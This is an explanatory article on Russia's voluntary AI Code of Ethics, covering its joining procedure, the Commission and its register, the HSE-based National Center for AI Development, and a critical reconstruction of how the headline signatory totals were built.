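# Russia's National Center for AI Development and the Signatories of the AI Code of Ethics

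## The Code of Ethics, its register and the National Center

Russia's Code of Ethics in the Field of AI (the Code) is a voluntary set of principles for organizations that develop, supply or use artificial intelligence. The AI Alliance, an industry association in which the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex are active, wrote it with government bodies. The first companies and universities signed it on 26 October 2021, and about 30 organizations had joined by the end of that year. In spring 2026 the Code's website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, showed a total of 1,294 signatories.

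The National Center for AI Development under the Government of the Russian Federation (the Center), an expert body that opened at HSE University in Moscow in 2022, has publicized totals of the Code's signatories. Its job included promoting ethical self-regulation, but others admitted signatories and kept the list. The significance of the total depends on who signed, who does the counting and how much a signature commits an organization to do.

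### What signatories agree to

In December 2020, President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI and wanted professionals and business to help write it. According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, the AI Alliance wrote the text jointly with the Economic Development Ministry and the Analytical Center under the Government of the Russian Federation, a research body that works for the cabinet. The code was a form of self-regulation, but the state was involved from the start. HSE University, whose experts took part, put the number of contributors at about 500. Ruslan Ibragimov, HSE's director of legal research and a participant in the drafting, expected the provisions to become part of technical standards and then law.

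The Russian text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, has one part on principles and another on how organizations join and apply them. It applies to "AI actors", a term that covers nearly everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle, including developers, customers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, outside experts, and the people who write AI standards and regulations. Its basic principle is a human-centred approach, under which human rights and freedoms are the highest value in developing the technology. This approach is also the code's main criterion for judging whether an actor behaves ethically.

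The wording of individual clauses matters more than the headings above them. Some clauses are worded as duties. AI actors must obey the law, including the law on personal data, and protect the data they process. They should not allow anyone to use AI to harm people's life or health, their property or the environment. They should also keep AI systems under human supervision and not hand moral choices over to them. A person or company that the law recognizes as responsible always answers for the consequences.

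Elsewhere the Code makes only recommendations. It recommends assessing a system's risks, including its social consequences and its effect on human rights. For critical applications, it welcomes an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body "in special cases" and without harm to the developer's trade secrets. It also recommends telling users that they are dealing with a machine where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake. The Commission for the Implementation of the Code (the Commission), which the signatories elect, answers common questions on the AI Alliance's site. There it calls disclosure desirable but opposes a universal requirement, since in many situations the use of AI is obvious or a notice would be unjustified.

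Under the Code's discrimination clause, AI actors must take steps to ensure that their algorithms and datasets do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. This duty does not cover a model that disadvantages a group by accident, although the next sentence recommends tools for detecting and preventing discrimination by race, sex, age, political views and other traits. If a company openly declares that its system applies different rules to different groups of users, the Code does not treat those rules as discrimination, even when the groups are defined by these same traits.

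The AI Alliance states on its website that the Code is non-binding, that adherence is voluntary, and that it applies only to civil developments, which excludes military AI. The preamble also limits the Code to ethical matters that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already govern, so each new statute on AI narrows its scope.

Clause 2.1 of the Code's second part may partly explain why firms sign. Under it, joining the Code and following it "may be taken into account" when someone decides on support measures for an AI actor, or when AI actors deal with one another. The clause doesn't specify an agency or guarantee any money, but a firm that hopes for a grant or a state contract still has some reason to sign, whatever it thinks of the principles.

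The English text, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), differs in content from the Russian original. It refers to the national legislation of the AI actors where the original refers to the Constitution, the National Security Strategy and the national AI strategy, and it omits references to Russia's "national priorities". The Russian text promotes a national school of AI development, with national software tools, which the English text changes to an "international" school. The original also covers foreign actors only where the AI system operates in Russia or affects people there, a limit missing from the English definition. The English wording suggests that foreign organizations sign that version. If they do, the single total on the website combines signatures to two somewhat different documents.

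### From application to register

The AI Alliance's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023), the regulation that governs the Commission, sets out the procedure for joining. An organization first applies by sending a letter to the AI Alliance, e-mailing a scan of the signed form, or completing the form on the website and signing it electronically. It can also apply through state systems, including Goskluch, a free government service for electronic signatures on a mobile phone, which TASS reported was used at the first signing.

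The Commission must then approve the applicant, and membership dates from that decision. A simple majority is enough if at least half the members take part, and they can vote remotely between meetings. The regulation describes accession as declaratory. The applicant states that it is joining, and the rules set no test of its products or practices. If a candidate looks doubtful, the Commission can discuss the case further at a session, or refer it to the signatories' representatives or to the Supervisory Board, a separate body meant to bring together state agencies, business, developers, experts and religious denominations.

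Each full signatory also appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for applying the Code inside the organization and serves as the contact for outsiders. The Code recommends making the appointment on joining or within two months. The officer organizes activities to introduce the Code at work, passes on the Commission's decisions and gives the Commission information as far as confidentiality allows. *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional article by the Global Digital Forum, a conference in Nizhny Novgorod, presents these officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian model.

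The officers meet at least once a year, approve the Commission's regulation, and elect its members and chair for two-year terms. At a meeting in July 2024 they re-elected Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, as chair, according to the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission for the Implementation of the AI* (2024). Full signatories therefore have a vote. Associate signatories, which are counted in the total through their membership of an association, take no part in the meetings or votes.

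Any checks on a signatory's conduct come after it joins. The AI Alliance's regulation provides for a working group that develops compliance criteria and assesses how well signatories carry out the Code. The Commission can request information from signatories and is supposed to send the Supervisory Board a yearly report on implementation. The penalties are mild. If an ethics officer repeatedly ignores requests without good reason or misses more than two meetings, the secretariat may ask the organization to name a replacement. If a signatory breaches the Code itself, the Commission can propose that the Supervisory Board expel it.

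Entry in the register is the final step in joining the Code. Under clause 2.4, in the AI Alliance's English version, an applicant writes to the Commission, and the register of those who have joined "is administered on a public website/portal". The preceding clause places the register within the Commission and, in the Russian text, assigns the role of the Commission's secretariat to the AI Alliance. The regulation specifies that the secretariat compiles the register, publishes it and checks it periodically. The secretariat must publish the details of a new signatory and its ethics officer within one working day of approval. An organization comes off the register if it asks to leave, ceases to exist, reorganizes or violates the Code, or if the Commission confirms that it does not meet the Code's requirements.

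So the association that led the drafting also receives the applications, publishes the list and checks it for errors. Its members and staff are prominent in the Commission too. Besides the chair, who is from Sberbank, the AI Alliance's site lists Yandex's director for AI technology and the association's own first deputy director general. The Commission also includes academics, lawyers and doctors, and the regulation calls for a balance between business and scientific and public organizations. This doesn't make the register wrong, but the rules provide for no outside audit, and the association has an obvious interest in a long list. The main safeguard is that anyone can look up who has signed, provided the secretariat publishes every name as the regulation requires.

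The Code's website addresses the Code to "the Government", among others, and invites applicants to join on equal terms with leading companies, universities and government agencies. But the AI Alliance's regulation provides for a register of commercial, scientific and public organizations, and it bars the Commission from considering how executive, legislative and judicial bodies, regulators or the Bank of Russia apply the Code. A ministry can therefore declare its support, but the Commission cannot review whether it follows through. Any total that includes government bodies counts some signatories that are exempt from this review.

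### The Center at HSE University

The Center was created after the Code and grew out of an expert unit at the Analytical Center, one of the Code's co-authors. The unit worked on the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", the government's main programme for carrying out its AI strategy, and had organized the forum where the first organizations signed the Code. In June 2022 HSE University's academic council considered a plan to move this work to the university. HSE University's *Концепция Национального центра развития искусственного интеллекта при Правительстве Российской Федерации* (2022) describes the Center as the unit's successor, with a matching structure and 36 staff drawn from the unit. It proposes as director Sergey Nakvasin, who was already running the unit as a deputy head of the Analytical Center.

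An earmarked federal subsidy was to fund the Center. HSE would house it, but the Economic Development Ministry would have a say in the choice of director, the annual plan and the method for calculating performance indicators. Most of the work had little to do with ethics. The Center was to monitor the AI strategy, prepare expert opinions for the government, measure how ready industries and regions were to adopt AI, and run the national AI portal.

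The Center had few duties related to ethics. The concept paper gives it a leading role in promoting the principles of ethical self-regulation, and its listed activities include a forum to identify the key ethical questions in the use of AI. More general tasks, such as preparing press releases and taking part in commissions and working groups on AI, could also serve the Code. The planned structure had no ethics unit. Its three departments and three smaller groups covered communications, analysis, digital services, project monitoring, expert support and finance.

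Nor does the paper contain any duty to register signatories, count them or check what they do. The subsidy's indicators point the same way. There were five:

- the share of planned activities whose completion the ministry confirmed
- the number of readiness indexes for industries and regions
- the number of forums held on AI ethics
- the number of analytical reports on leading research centres and technology companies
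- the number of online portals that the Center developed and maintained

The Center could have met all of these targets in a year when nobody new signed the Code. Its funding gave it a formal incentive to hold a forum, which is a convenient place for a signing ceremony, but not to add signatories.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko announced the Center's launch in August 2022. The news agency Interfax reported the opening on 9 September in *National Center for AI Development opens in Russia* (2022), with Nakvasin as director. The government had not yet settled how to pay the subsidy, although the ministry had drafted the documents. The tasks that Chernyshenko's office described largely matched those in the concept paper, including an international forum on AI ethics. They also included a digital tool for tracking members of the AI community, which is the closest of the Center's tasks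 to a register, but Interfax did not connect it with the Code.

Broadly, the Commission admits organizations, the AI Alliance keeps the register of signatories, and the Center brings people together and spreads the news. The fourth ethics forum, in October 2024, for example, drew more than 70 speakers and over 300 experts in the hall, according to the national AI portal, where the Center appears in English as the National Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. The AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024) reports that sixteen organizations, eight of them foreign, signed the Code at the forum. HSE University's *Политика использования Cookies* (2023), the portal's cookie policy, names HSE as the portal's registered owner.

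The Center also had a small role in the Code's own organization. The AI Alliance's site lists Sergey Astakhov of the National Center for AI Development in the working group that collects best practices, one of seven working groups. The entry may be out of date, because the AI Alliance gave his employer as the Analytical Center when the Commission took him on as an observer in July 2024, and the site's list of Commission members does the same. Observers have no vote under the Commission's rules, so this seat gave him no formal say over who joined.

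On 18 September 2024 the Center announced that 423 organizations had signed the Code on the occasion of a technology congress. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a notice from a regulatory news service, reported the figure to readers abroad, citing the Center. The AI Alliance published the same number on the same day in *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). Since the Alliance receives the applications and keeps the register, the Center presumably got its figure from there, so its announcement is weak evidence of a second count.

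## From the first signing to 400 signatories, 2021 to mid-2024

The first organizations signed the Code at the offices of TASS in Moscow, during a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". The signatories included Sber, Yandex, the social media company VK, the telecoms companies MTS and Rostelecom, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. Universities also signed, including HSE University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and ITMO in St Petersburg. HSE also lists the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, and the Sirius educational centre among that day's signatories, but neither is on the public list that the AI Alliance posted two years later.

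The next day RUSSOFT, in *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021), reported a forecast that at least one hundred Russian AI companies would join by the end of the year. About 30 organizations of all kinds had joined by then. Eight of them signed at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference, so the October forum must have brought in about 22. Digital Economy's regulatory digest, *Регуляторный дайджест искусственного интеллекта* (2023), gives a total of more than 160 signatories and growth of more than sevenfold since the Code's adoption, which suggests a similar starting figure.

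The AI Alliance first announced more than 100 signatories in August 2022, almost eight months after the deadline. Even then the forecast had not been met, because it referred to companies, and about a third of the 100 names on an early version of the AI Alliance's public list are universities, public bodies and non-profit organizations.

### The rounds of signing

Most of the growth in 2022 came from outside Moscow, where the AI Alliance held signing ceremonies for groups of local organizations at industry and regional forums. The AI Alliance's *Twenty organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022) describes the first of that year's large rounds, at the CIPR technology conference in Nizhny Novgorod. The city administration signed alongside 19 companies and institutions from the region. Six days later, the AI Alliance held another round in Khanty-Mansiysk, in the oil-producing part of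 western Siberia. Its *Twelve organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022) lists a state university, a polytechnic college and a youth centre among the new signatories.

The table follows the totals as the AI Alliance announced them.

| Date | Event | New signatories | Headline total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | AI Journey | 8 | about 30 |
| 2 June 2022 | CIPR, Nizhny Novgorod | 20 | more than 60 |
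| 8 June 2022 | IT forum, Khanty-Mansiysk | 12 | more than 70 |
| 23 August 2022 | Technoprom, Novosibirsk | 14 | more than 100 |
| 7 September 2022 | Eastern Economic Forum, Vladivostok | 11 | more than 100 |
| 24 October 2022 | Congress at Tomsk State University | 10 | more than 100 |
| November 2022 | AI Journey | 12 | 113 |
| 27 July 2023 | Russia–Africa forum, St Petersburg | 15 | almost 200 |
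| September 2023 | Approvals by the Commission | 39 | 226 |
| 23 November 2023 | AI Journey | 11 | more than 330 |
| 24 May 2024 | Amur Economic Forum, Blagoveshchensk | 9 | more than 370 |
| 27 May 2024 | Russian Internet Forum, Moscow | 8 | more than 380 |
| 31 May 2024 | Gravitation university prize, Moscow | 7 | more than 380 |
| Summer 2024 | Further accessions | more than 30 | more than 400 |

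These totals are inconsistent. If more than 100 organizations had joined by late August 2022, the rounds in Vladivostok and Tomsk and at AI Journey should have brought the total to at least 133. But Chernyshenko gave it as 113, according to the AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. The later public list, which runs roughly in order of joining, suggests that 113 was too low. The twelve companies from that ceremony, including Russian Railways and the petrochemicals group Sibur, are numbered 138 to 149. Number 113 is a medical software firm listed just before the Tomsk group, so Chernyshenko may have used a count that was about a month old.

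The same list includes 73 of the 79 organizations that the AI Alliance named at the six 2022 rounds in the table. The exceptions include a regional branch of Sberbank, which signed in Nizhny Novgorod although its parent had already joined, and Maritime State University, one of eleven newcomers named in the AI Alliance's *New organizations joined the AI Ethics Code at the Eastern Economic Forum* (2022). All ten organizations from the Tomsk round are on the list. Seven of them were universities and research centres, according to the AI Alliance's *A new round of signing the Code of Ethics took place* (2022).

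In July 2023, foreign companies joined the Code as a group for the first time. The AI Alliance's *At the Russia-Africa forum, 15 foreign companies joined the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2023) lists their home countries, which were ten African countries, Cyprus and Israel. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC incorrectly reported that Kenya was among 12 African countries that had signed the Code. The signatories were private companies rather than states, and the 12 countries included Cyprus and Israel.

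The next total may not have included these firms. According to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2023), the Commission's 39 approvals brought the number of signatories to 226, implying that there were 187 before. But the July announcement gave a figure of more than 180 Russian signatories plus 15 foreign ones, which makes at least 195. On the public list, a new batch of 39 entries, mostly in alphabetical order, begins after entry 187 and ends at 226. The September figure therefore looks like a count of the list, which has no recognizable entries for the African companies, even though the announcement mentioned signatories from 17 jurisdictions.

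The number of signatories then rose from 226 to more than 330 in about ten weeks, the largest jump of the period. Only eleven organizations signed at AI Journey that November, including the banks Rosselkhozbank and Rosbank and participants from Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Cuba, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023). Around ninety others must have joined without signing at that ceremony.

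Growth then slowed, and the next 70 or so signatories took until the summer of 2024 to join. They came in small rounds and were more varied than before. In April, the AI Alliance's *RIGF 2024* (2024) reported five new signatories, including an association of advertising agencies and the consumer goods company SPLAT Global. The AI Alliance's *AEF 2024* (2024) lists nine from the Amur region in May, including a soybean research institute, the regional justice ministry and the regional court. The ministry and the court are exempt from the Commission's review.

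Three days later, the online retailer Ozon and the UK-based company V-office joined, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at RIF 2024* (2024). V-office's joining should have raised the number of foreign participants, but the AI Alliance's *New entrants join the AI Code of Ethics* (2024), issued on 31 May, still gave it as 27 from 20 countries, the same as in November 2023. The figure seems to have been copied from one announcement to the next.

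### Who was on the list in November 2023

The AI Alliance's public list from November 2023, going by the date in its file path, has 247 numbered entries. Sorting them by name and legal form gives approximate shares:

| Type of organization | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including state-owned ones | 156 | 63% |
| Universities, colleges and research institutes | 47 | 19% |
| Public bodies and state institutions | 30 | 12% |
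| Non-profit organizations | 14 | 6% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Rosatom is a state corporation but counts here as a company, and a federal medical centre could go under research or under public institutions. Under any reasonable sorting, though, companies make up a clear majority and the state is present in every row.

Many of the companies are small software firms from the cities where ceremonies took place. Others are among the largest businesses in Russia, such as Russian Railways, the pipeline operator Transneft, the electricity grid company Rosseti and the bank VTB. These are mainly users of AI, which fits the Code's broad definition of an AI actor. Corporate groups can appear several times. Gazprom, Gazprom Neft, Gazprombank and the transport company Gazpromtrans are all separate signatories.

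Seventeen of the public bodies are government authorities. Three are federal: Rostechnadzor, which supervises industrial and nuclear safety; Rostransnadzor, the transport inspectorate; and Rossotrudnichestvo, which promotes Russian culture and cooperation abroad. The other 14 are regional or municipal, mostly digital ministries or IT departments. The remaining public bodies are state-run institutions, including a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd. A theatre that uses AI can sign the Code, but its signature has little effect on how Russian developers behave.

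The Penza region's digital ministry appears on the list twice, at numbers 187 and 203, so the list has at most 246 different organizations. This error is small compared with the gap between the list and the headline total, which was more than 330 the same month.

The 27 foreign participants and a set of ministries and agencies, which the AI Alliance lists in a separate file, probably account for most of it. The March 2024 version of that file, which AI Alliance (2024) published in English, has 41 federal and 17 regional entries, including two for the Irkutsk digital ministry. The federal entries include the foreign, transport, energy and agriculture ministries, the tax and customs services, the statistics office and the directorate that manages the president's property.

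The three groups add up to 332 (247 + 58 + 27), which matches "over 330". This may be a coincidence, since the file on public bodies is four months newer than the main list. If the AI Alliance did calculate its total this way, it counted some members twice, because 16 authorities, including Rossotrudnichestvo and most of the regional digital ministries, are in both files. Without the duplicates, the sum is about 314. The headline total would then be roughly 5% too high, and almost a fifth of the organizations behind it would be government authorities.

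### Why organizations joined

Signing took little effort, and at several ceremonies participants could sign on the spot by mobile phone. It gave an organization a public occasion with senior people present. Chernyshenko attended the first forum, CIPR, the Eastern Economic Forum and AI Journey in both 2022 and 2023. For a small firm in Nizhny Novgorod, a ceremony with a deputy prime minister and the regional governor was worthwhile regardless of the document's content.

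The organizers also offered signatories a place alongside the leading companies. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy head of Sberbank, welcomed those who joined in November 2022 as participants in developing ethical standards, and full signatories did get a vote. At the first signing, Tatyana Matveeva, head of the presidential department for information and communication technologies, had said the Code would give Russian developers confidence in taking products to foreign markets. None of these speakers gave evidence that any foreign customer had asked for the Code.

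On 16 November 2023, Matveeva and Neznamov, the Commission's chair, presented the first prizes for AI ethics, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Award*. One went to the IT department of the Khanty-Mansi region, itself a signatory. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Forum* (2024) describes a second ceremony in October 2024.

The first prizes were part of that year's ethics forum, "Generation GPT: Red Lines". The Center was the forum's main organizer, according to an account published by Orthodoxia News Agency. Forums of this kind also counted towards the Center's performance indicators. Two months before the forum, the AI Alliance's announcement of 226 signatories had named the Center as a supporter of the Code, where other announcements named the Analytical Center. But the AI Alliance and Sberbank organized most of the signing ceremonies.

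Publicity is a more plausible motive for companies to sign than for ministries, since a tax service, for example, has no customers to impress. Dozens of federal agencies are also unlikely to have found the same voluntary code independently, which suggests that someone told them to sign. However, there is no public evidence of a presidential or government order, or of a letter, instructing public bodies to join.

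The list of instructions that Putin approved on 29 January 2023, following AI Journey, does not mention the Code or joining it, although it would be the most likely document to do so. Under the instructions, the government was to make companies that receive federal subsidies use modern technologies, including AI, and to write AI adoption into every national project. The list also gave the AI Alliance a role in a series of tasks, from removing legal obstacles to rating universities.

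The timing also suggests that the list was not the cause. At CIPR in June 2022, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said that 20 federal agencies had confirmed they were ready to join. By late August, more than 40 federal ministries had expressed interest and a large event for them was in preparation, according to the AI Alliance's *Technoprom 2022* (2022). The later file has 41 federal names. So the agencies had probably been asked, and had answered, months before Putin approved his instructions.

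The regional entries also suggest requests from above. Four Volgograd institutions, including the theatre and the planetarium, joined in the same batch in 2023. Sakhalin's only entry in the March 2024 file was its digital ministry. A year later, the Russian version from AI Alliance (2025) listed 32 more Sakhalin bodies, including the veterinary agency and the civil registry. A regional government does not usually sign up department by department unless someone at the top has asked for it. Such a request could have been a phone call or a line in the minutes of a meeting, neither of which would normally become public.

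## Mass accession through associations and abroad, from September 2024

By the summer of 2024 the Code had a little over 400 signatories and was gaining them a few at a time. On 18 September the Center announced the 423 accessions at the International Technology Congress, which brought the total to 820.

### How the total doubled in a day

Most of the 423 joined through an association they belonged to rather than signing themselves. According to the AI Alliance, this was the first event at which organizations joined this way, as associate signatories. The two associations that took part were RUSSOFT, which represents software companies, and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence (ALRII). Only ten organizations signed separately, including the automation software company PIX Robotics.

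DataGuidance summarized the Center's press release without mentioning associates. The Russian original may have been more detailed, but anyone who relied on the summary would have thought that 423 organizations had each decided to sign.

Associates take no part in implementing the Code, so a member company of RUSSOFT need not appoint an ethics officer. The AI Alliance's announcement gives no sign that the associations asked each member to agree, so some of these companies may not know that they are included in the total.

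It is unclear whether the 423 include the ten separate signatories. If they do, about 413 organizations joined through the associations, and the total of 820 consists of 413 associates and 407 full signatories. If they do not, all 423 were associates and there were 397 full signatories. Either way, associates made up about half of the total.

Neither version quite fits the AI Alliance's earlier announcements, which had already put the number of signatories above 400 that summer. Subtracting 423 from 820 leaves 397 signatories before the congress, and subtracting the ten as well leaves 387. The small shortfall in the first version may be due to a clean-up. By November 2024 the AI Alliance had removed government authorities from the main public list, including the 16 that were also on the list of public bodies. Removing these duplicates from a total just above 400 would leave about 397.

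The new total probably also contained duplicates. Sergey Votyakov, whom the AI Alliance lists as a member of the Commission, is chairman of RUSSOFT's board and a senior director at PIX Robotics. If PIX Robotics is a member of RUSSOFT, as seems likely, it could have been counted both as an associate and as one of the ten. Any RUSSOFT member that had signed in earlier years could also have been counted twice. Votyakov's seat also means that RUSSOFT is represented on the Commission, although its members, as associates, are not.

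At the congress, Tatyana Matveeva, the presidential official who had spoken at the first signing, said she hoped that all participants would follow the Code's principles "regardless of their status", which acknowledged that there were two kinds of participant. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova said that so many IT companies joining showed how responsibly developers treated users' rights. She added that the growing number of voluntary participants was making the Code's norms universal, and that these norms might become the basis of federal laws. But a developer's membership of a trade association is weak evidence of its views on ethics, and even weaker evidence of its conduct.

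RUSSOFT's president, Valentin Makarov, said Russian companies could not become leaders by selling AI only in their relatively small home market, so they needed partnerships and common standards with the BRICS countries. Joining the Code was meant to show that the industry was ready for such cooperation.

### The totals since then

After the congress, the AI Alliance went back to small signing ceremonies. The next was at the AI ethics forum in October 2024, where the AI Alliance listed the large online bank T-Bank and RUDN University in Moscow among the new signatories. Two weeks later, the government of the Sverdlovsk region and the business software company SKB Kontur signed in Yekaterinburg, according to the AI Alliance's *The signing ceremony of the AI Code of Ethics* (2024).

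| Date | Event | New signatories | Headline total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2024 | International Technology Congress | 423 | 820 |
| 9 October 2024 | AI Ethics Forum | 16 | over 800 |
| October 2024 | IT forum in Belarus | 6 | not given |
| 24 October 2024 | Forum of the Future, Yekaterinburg | 4 | over 850 |
| Late 2024 | AI Journey | 17 | not given |
| 6 June 2025 | Global Digital Forum, Nizhny Novgorod | 33 | over 900 |
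| 17 September 2025 | Signing that included three associations | 73 | not given |
| Spring 2026 | Counter on the Code's website | – | 1,294 |

The figure of 1,294 appears to be the latest. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko promoted the Code in a lecture at a youth festival in September 2026, quoting its principle that a human must remain responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations. The broadcaster RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports no new total.

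### Headline totals and public lists

The AI Alliance publishes signatories' names in three files: a main list of Russian companies, universities and other organizations; a list of public bodies; and a list of foreign signatories. None lists the members of RUSSOFT or ALRII. Each association has a single entry on the main list, while at least nine of the ten organizations that signed separately in September 2024 have their own entries.

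The headline totals can be tested by adding up the three files and then adding the associates. Each column below uses the latest file available at that date and assumes that 413 associates joined in 2024.

| | Late 2024 | June 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list | 325 | 325 | 453 |
| Public bodies | 58 | 97 | 97 |
| Foreign signatories | 42 | 84 | 84 |
| All three lists | 425 | 506 | 634 |
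| With 413 associates | 838 | 919 | 1,047 |
| Headline total | over 850 | over 900 | 1,294 (spring 2026) |

The sums for late 2024 and June 2025 are close to the headline totals. The small gap in the first column is unsurprising because the list of public bodies was about eight months old by then. So the headline total seems to be the number of entries on the three lists plus the associates, whom outsiders cannot check.

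The AI Alliance's March 2025 list of public bodies has 44 federal entries, 52 regional and municipal ones, and the Amur regional court. The three federal additions since March 2024 are the water resources agency, the forestry agency and Rostechnadzor, which was previously on the main list.

The final column is harder to explain, because about 250 of the 1,294 signatories are neither on the 2025 lists nor among the 2024 associates. The obvious candidates are the members of the three associations that joined on 17 September 2025. Two of the new entries on the main list from October 2025 are clearly associations: a consortium for robotics and intelligent control systems, and an association for the global development of AI and robotics. The third is hard to identify.

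However, the AI Alliance reported in a headline on its website that 73 organizations joined that day. The equivalent figure in 2024, 423, included the associations' members. If the AI Alliance counted the same way in 2025, the 73 already include any members of the associations, and most of the missing 250 must have come from other sources, such as later signings that the website does not describe. If the 73 are only the organizations that signed individually, the associations' members could account for all of the missing 250. The AI Alliance has not said how many members the three associations brought in.

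Associates make up about a third of the 1,294 signatories if only those from 2024 are counted, and about half if the missing 250 are also associates. New entries on the main list account for at most 128 of the roughly 375 signatories added between June 2025 and spring 2026. The associations are therefore the most likely explanation for most of that increase, but there is no proof.

### The newer Russian signatories

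Some well-known companies joined in this period or shortly before it. The AI Alliance's list from November 2024 includes T-Bank, the online retailer Ozon, the gas producer Novatek and the property platform Domclick, as well as Plekhanov University of Economics and a society of Moscow physicians. Most of the large state companies had already signed by then.

The growth in 2025 came mainly from much smaller businesses. More than nine in ten of the new entries on the AI Alliance's list from October 2025 are companies or sole traders. Judging by their names, a large share develop software or AI products, including Siberian Neural Networks, Chat Boost and AI Deepfake. A few of the new entries are better known, such as the facial recognition developer NtechLab and Letovo, a private school near Moscow.

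This makes the list more relevant in one respect, because a small company that builds chatbots or computer vision systems is closer to the Code's subject than a planetarium or a pipeline operator. But such companies also have the fewest resources to follow the Code's recommendations, such as assessing a system's social consequences, and in a company of one or two people the owner is likely to be the ethics officer too.

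The October 2025 list runs to number 453 but names slightly fewer organizations. Rosatom's Technical Academy and the company Soyer each appear twice. The name Computer Vision Systems also appears twice, though these could be two different companies. A medical firm, FDLab, seems to be listed under both its full name and its abbreviation. These errors affect about 1% of the entries, so they barely change the total, but they suggest that nobody carefully checks new applications against the existing list.

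The missing names of associates are a bigger problem for anyone using the list. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky, the mobile operator MegaFon and Alfa-Bank, one of Russia's largest private banks, are not on it by name, but any of them could be among the 1,294 through an association. A customer or journalist could not tell from the public files whether such a company had committed to the Code.

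### Foreign signatories

The number of foreign signatories tripled in about a year, from 27 to 84. After eight foreign organizations signed at the October 2024 ethics forum, the AI Alliance still gave the old total of 27. Two weeks later the reported total was 42 from 24 countries, which matches the sum of the original 27, V-office from May 2024, the eight from the forum and six from Belarus.

The AI Alliance's foreign list from November 2024 has the same number of entries. Eleven are from Belarus, mostly universities and institutes of the national academy of sciences, along with Sber's local subsidiary. Many of the others are small African companies, including an events management firm and an online trade show. Nine more had joined by April 2025, when the list had 51 entries. They included a science park in Havana, a Chilean robotics association and an Indonesian body that promotes AI research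 in industry.

The largest step came on 6 June 2025 at the Global Digital Forum, where 33 organizations from 22 countries joined, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). The announcement's country list has 24 entries, but Ghana and Congo each appear twice. The foreign list also grew by 33, from 51 to 84.

The names match less well. On the AI Alliance's list from June 2025, four of the newcomers appear twice: the Nuru Trust Network and Glen Nests from Kenya, the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations, and Startup Campus from Indonesia. The list has about 77 different names, so the announcement's figure of "over 80 foreign companies" is a little too high. Only about half of them are companies. The rest are mainly universities, research institutes, charities and associations, along with a communications ministry, apparently Syria's.

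Several of the foreign signatories had existing ties to Russia. They include Sber's Belarusian bank, the Ghana-Russia Center and the Moroccan committee for the World Youth Festival, which Russia organizes. The University of Lisbon School of Law is one of the few Western European signatories. It is unclear whether the school itself decided to join or one of its researchers signed, since the only Portuguese member of the Code's international council is an associate member of a research institute there.

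No organization from the United States or China is on the list, so none of the foreign developers of the most advanced AI models has signed. Most of the foreign signatories are users of AI, small developers or groups that promote digital technology. They may have good reasons to want a set of ethical principles, and joining the Code is free, but their signatures do not affect how the leading foreign models work.

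Russian organizers described these signatures in much grander terms. Shortly before the June ceremony, the Global Digital Forum called the Code a "global focal point" in the title of its promotional article. Afterwards, the AI Alliance said the Code "sets international standards" and the new signatories strengthened the position of Russia and its partners in the global technology market. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, who chairs the Commission, said a "massive accession of new countries" confirmed worldwide demand for ethical standards.

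But no country had joined. A consultancy in Saudi Arabia or a web company in Bangladesh cannot commit its government. Nor is the Code a formal international standard. Neznamov's wording repeats the mistake the Kenyan broadcaster KBC made in 2023, but it served a purpose for him, because 22 countries sound more impressive than 33 mostly small organizations.

The foreign signatories have since gained a forum, the International Expert Council on AI Ethics. According to the AI Alliance's website, the council brings together signatories and specialists and has 40 members from 23 countries. Its joint heads are Fadwa AlBawardi, chief executive of the Saudi firm FSAB Consulting, and Sergey Kladko of Neimark University in Nizhny Novgorod. Two of its three Russian members work at Sberbank. One of the council's main tasks is to prepare an international document on how different cultures interpret and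 apply shared ethical principles for AI.

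## The Center's successor, the 2026 AI law and the Code's practical effect

In June 2025, days after the foreign signing ceremony in Nizhny Novgorod, the government announced the AI Development Center, a new body with a name similar to the Center's. It is a federal project office within the Analytical Center. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who also heads the government's staff, oversees it.

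### The AI Development Center

Ildar Akhmetov heads the Artificial Intelligence Development Center. The Center selects AI tools that already work in one place and spreads them to others, coordinates agencies, regions and businesses, gives expert support, and organizes international cooperation, according to Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025). It also has a role in regulating the security of AI. When it held its first session in August 2025, about ten tools were ready for use across the country, including services for analysing maps, processing documents and handling citizens' appeals, according to www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development* (2025).

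The older Center at HSE did more monitoring and analysis than the new body, but their work overlaps. Under HSE University's concept paper, the Center was to help federal and regional authorities introduce AI. In *National Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence under the Government*, a profile written for the national AI portal, the Center called itself "a platform for selecting effective solutions", which is close to the new body's main task.

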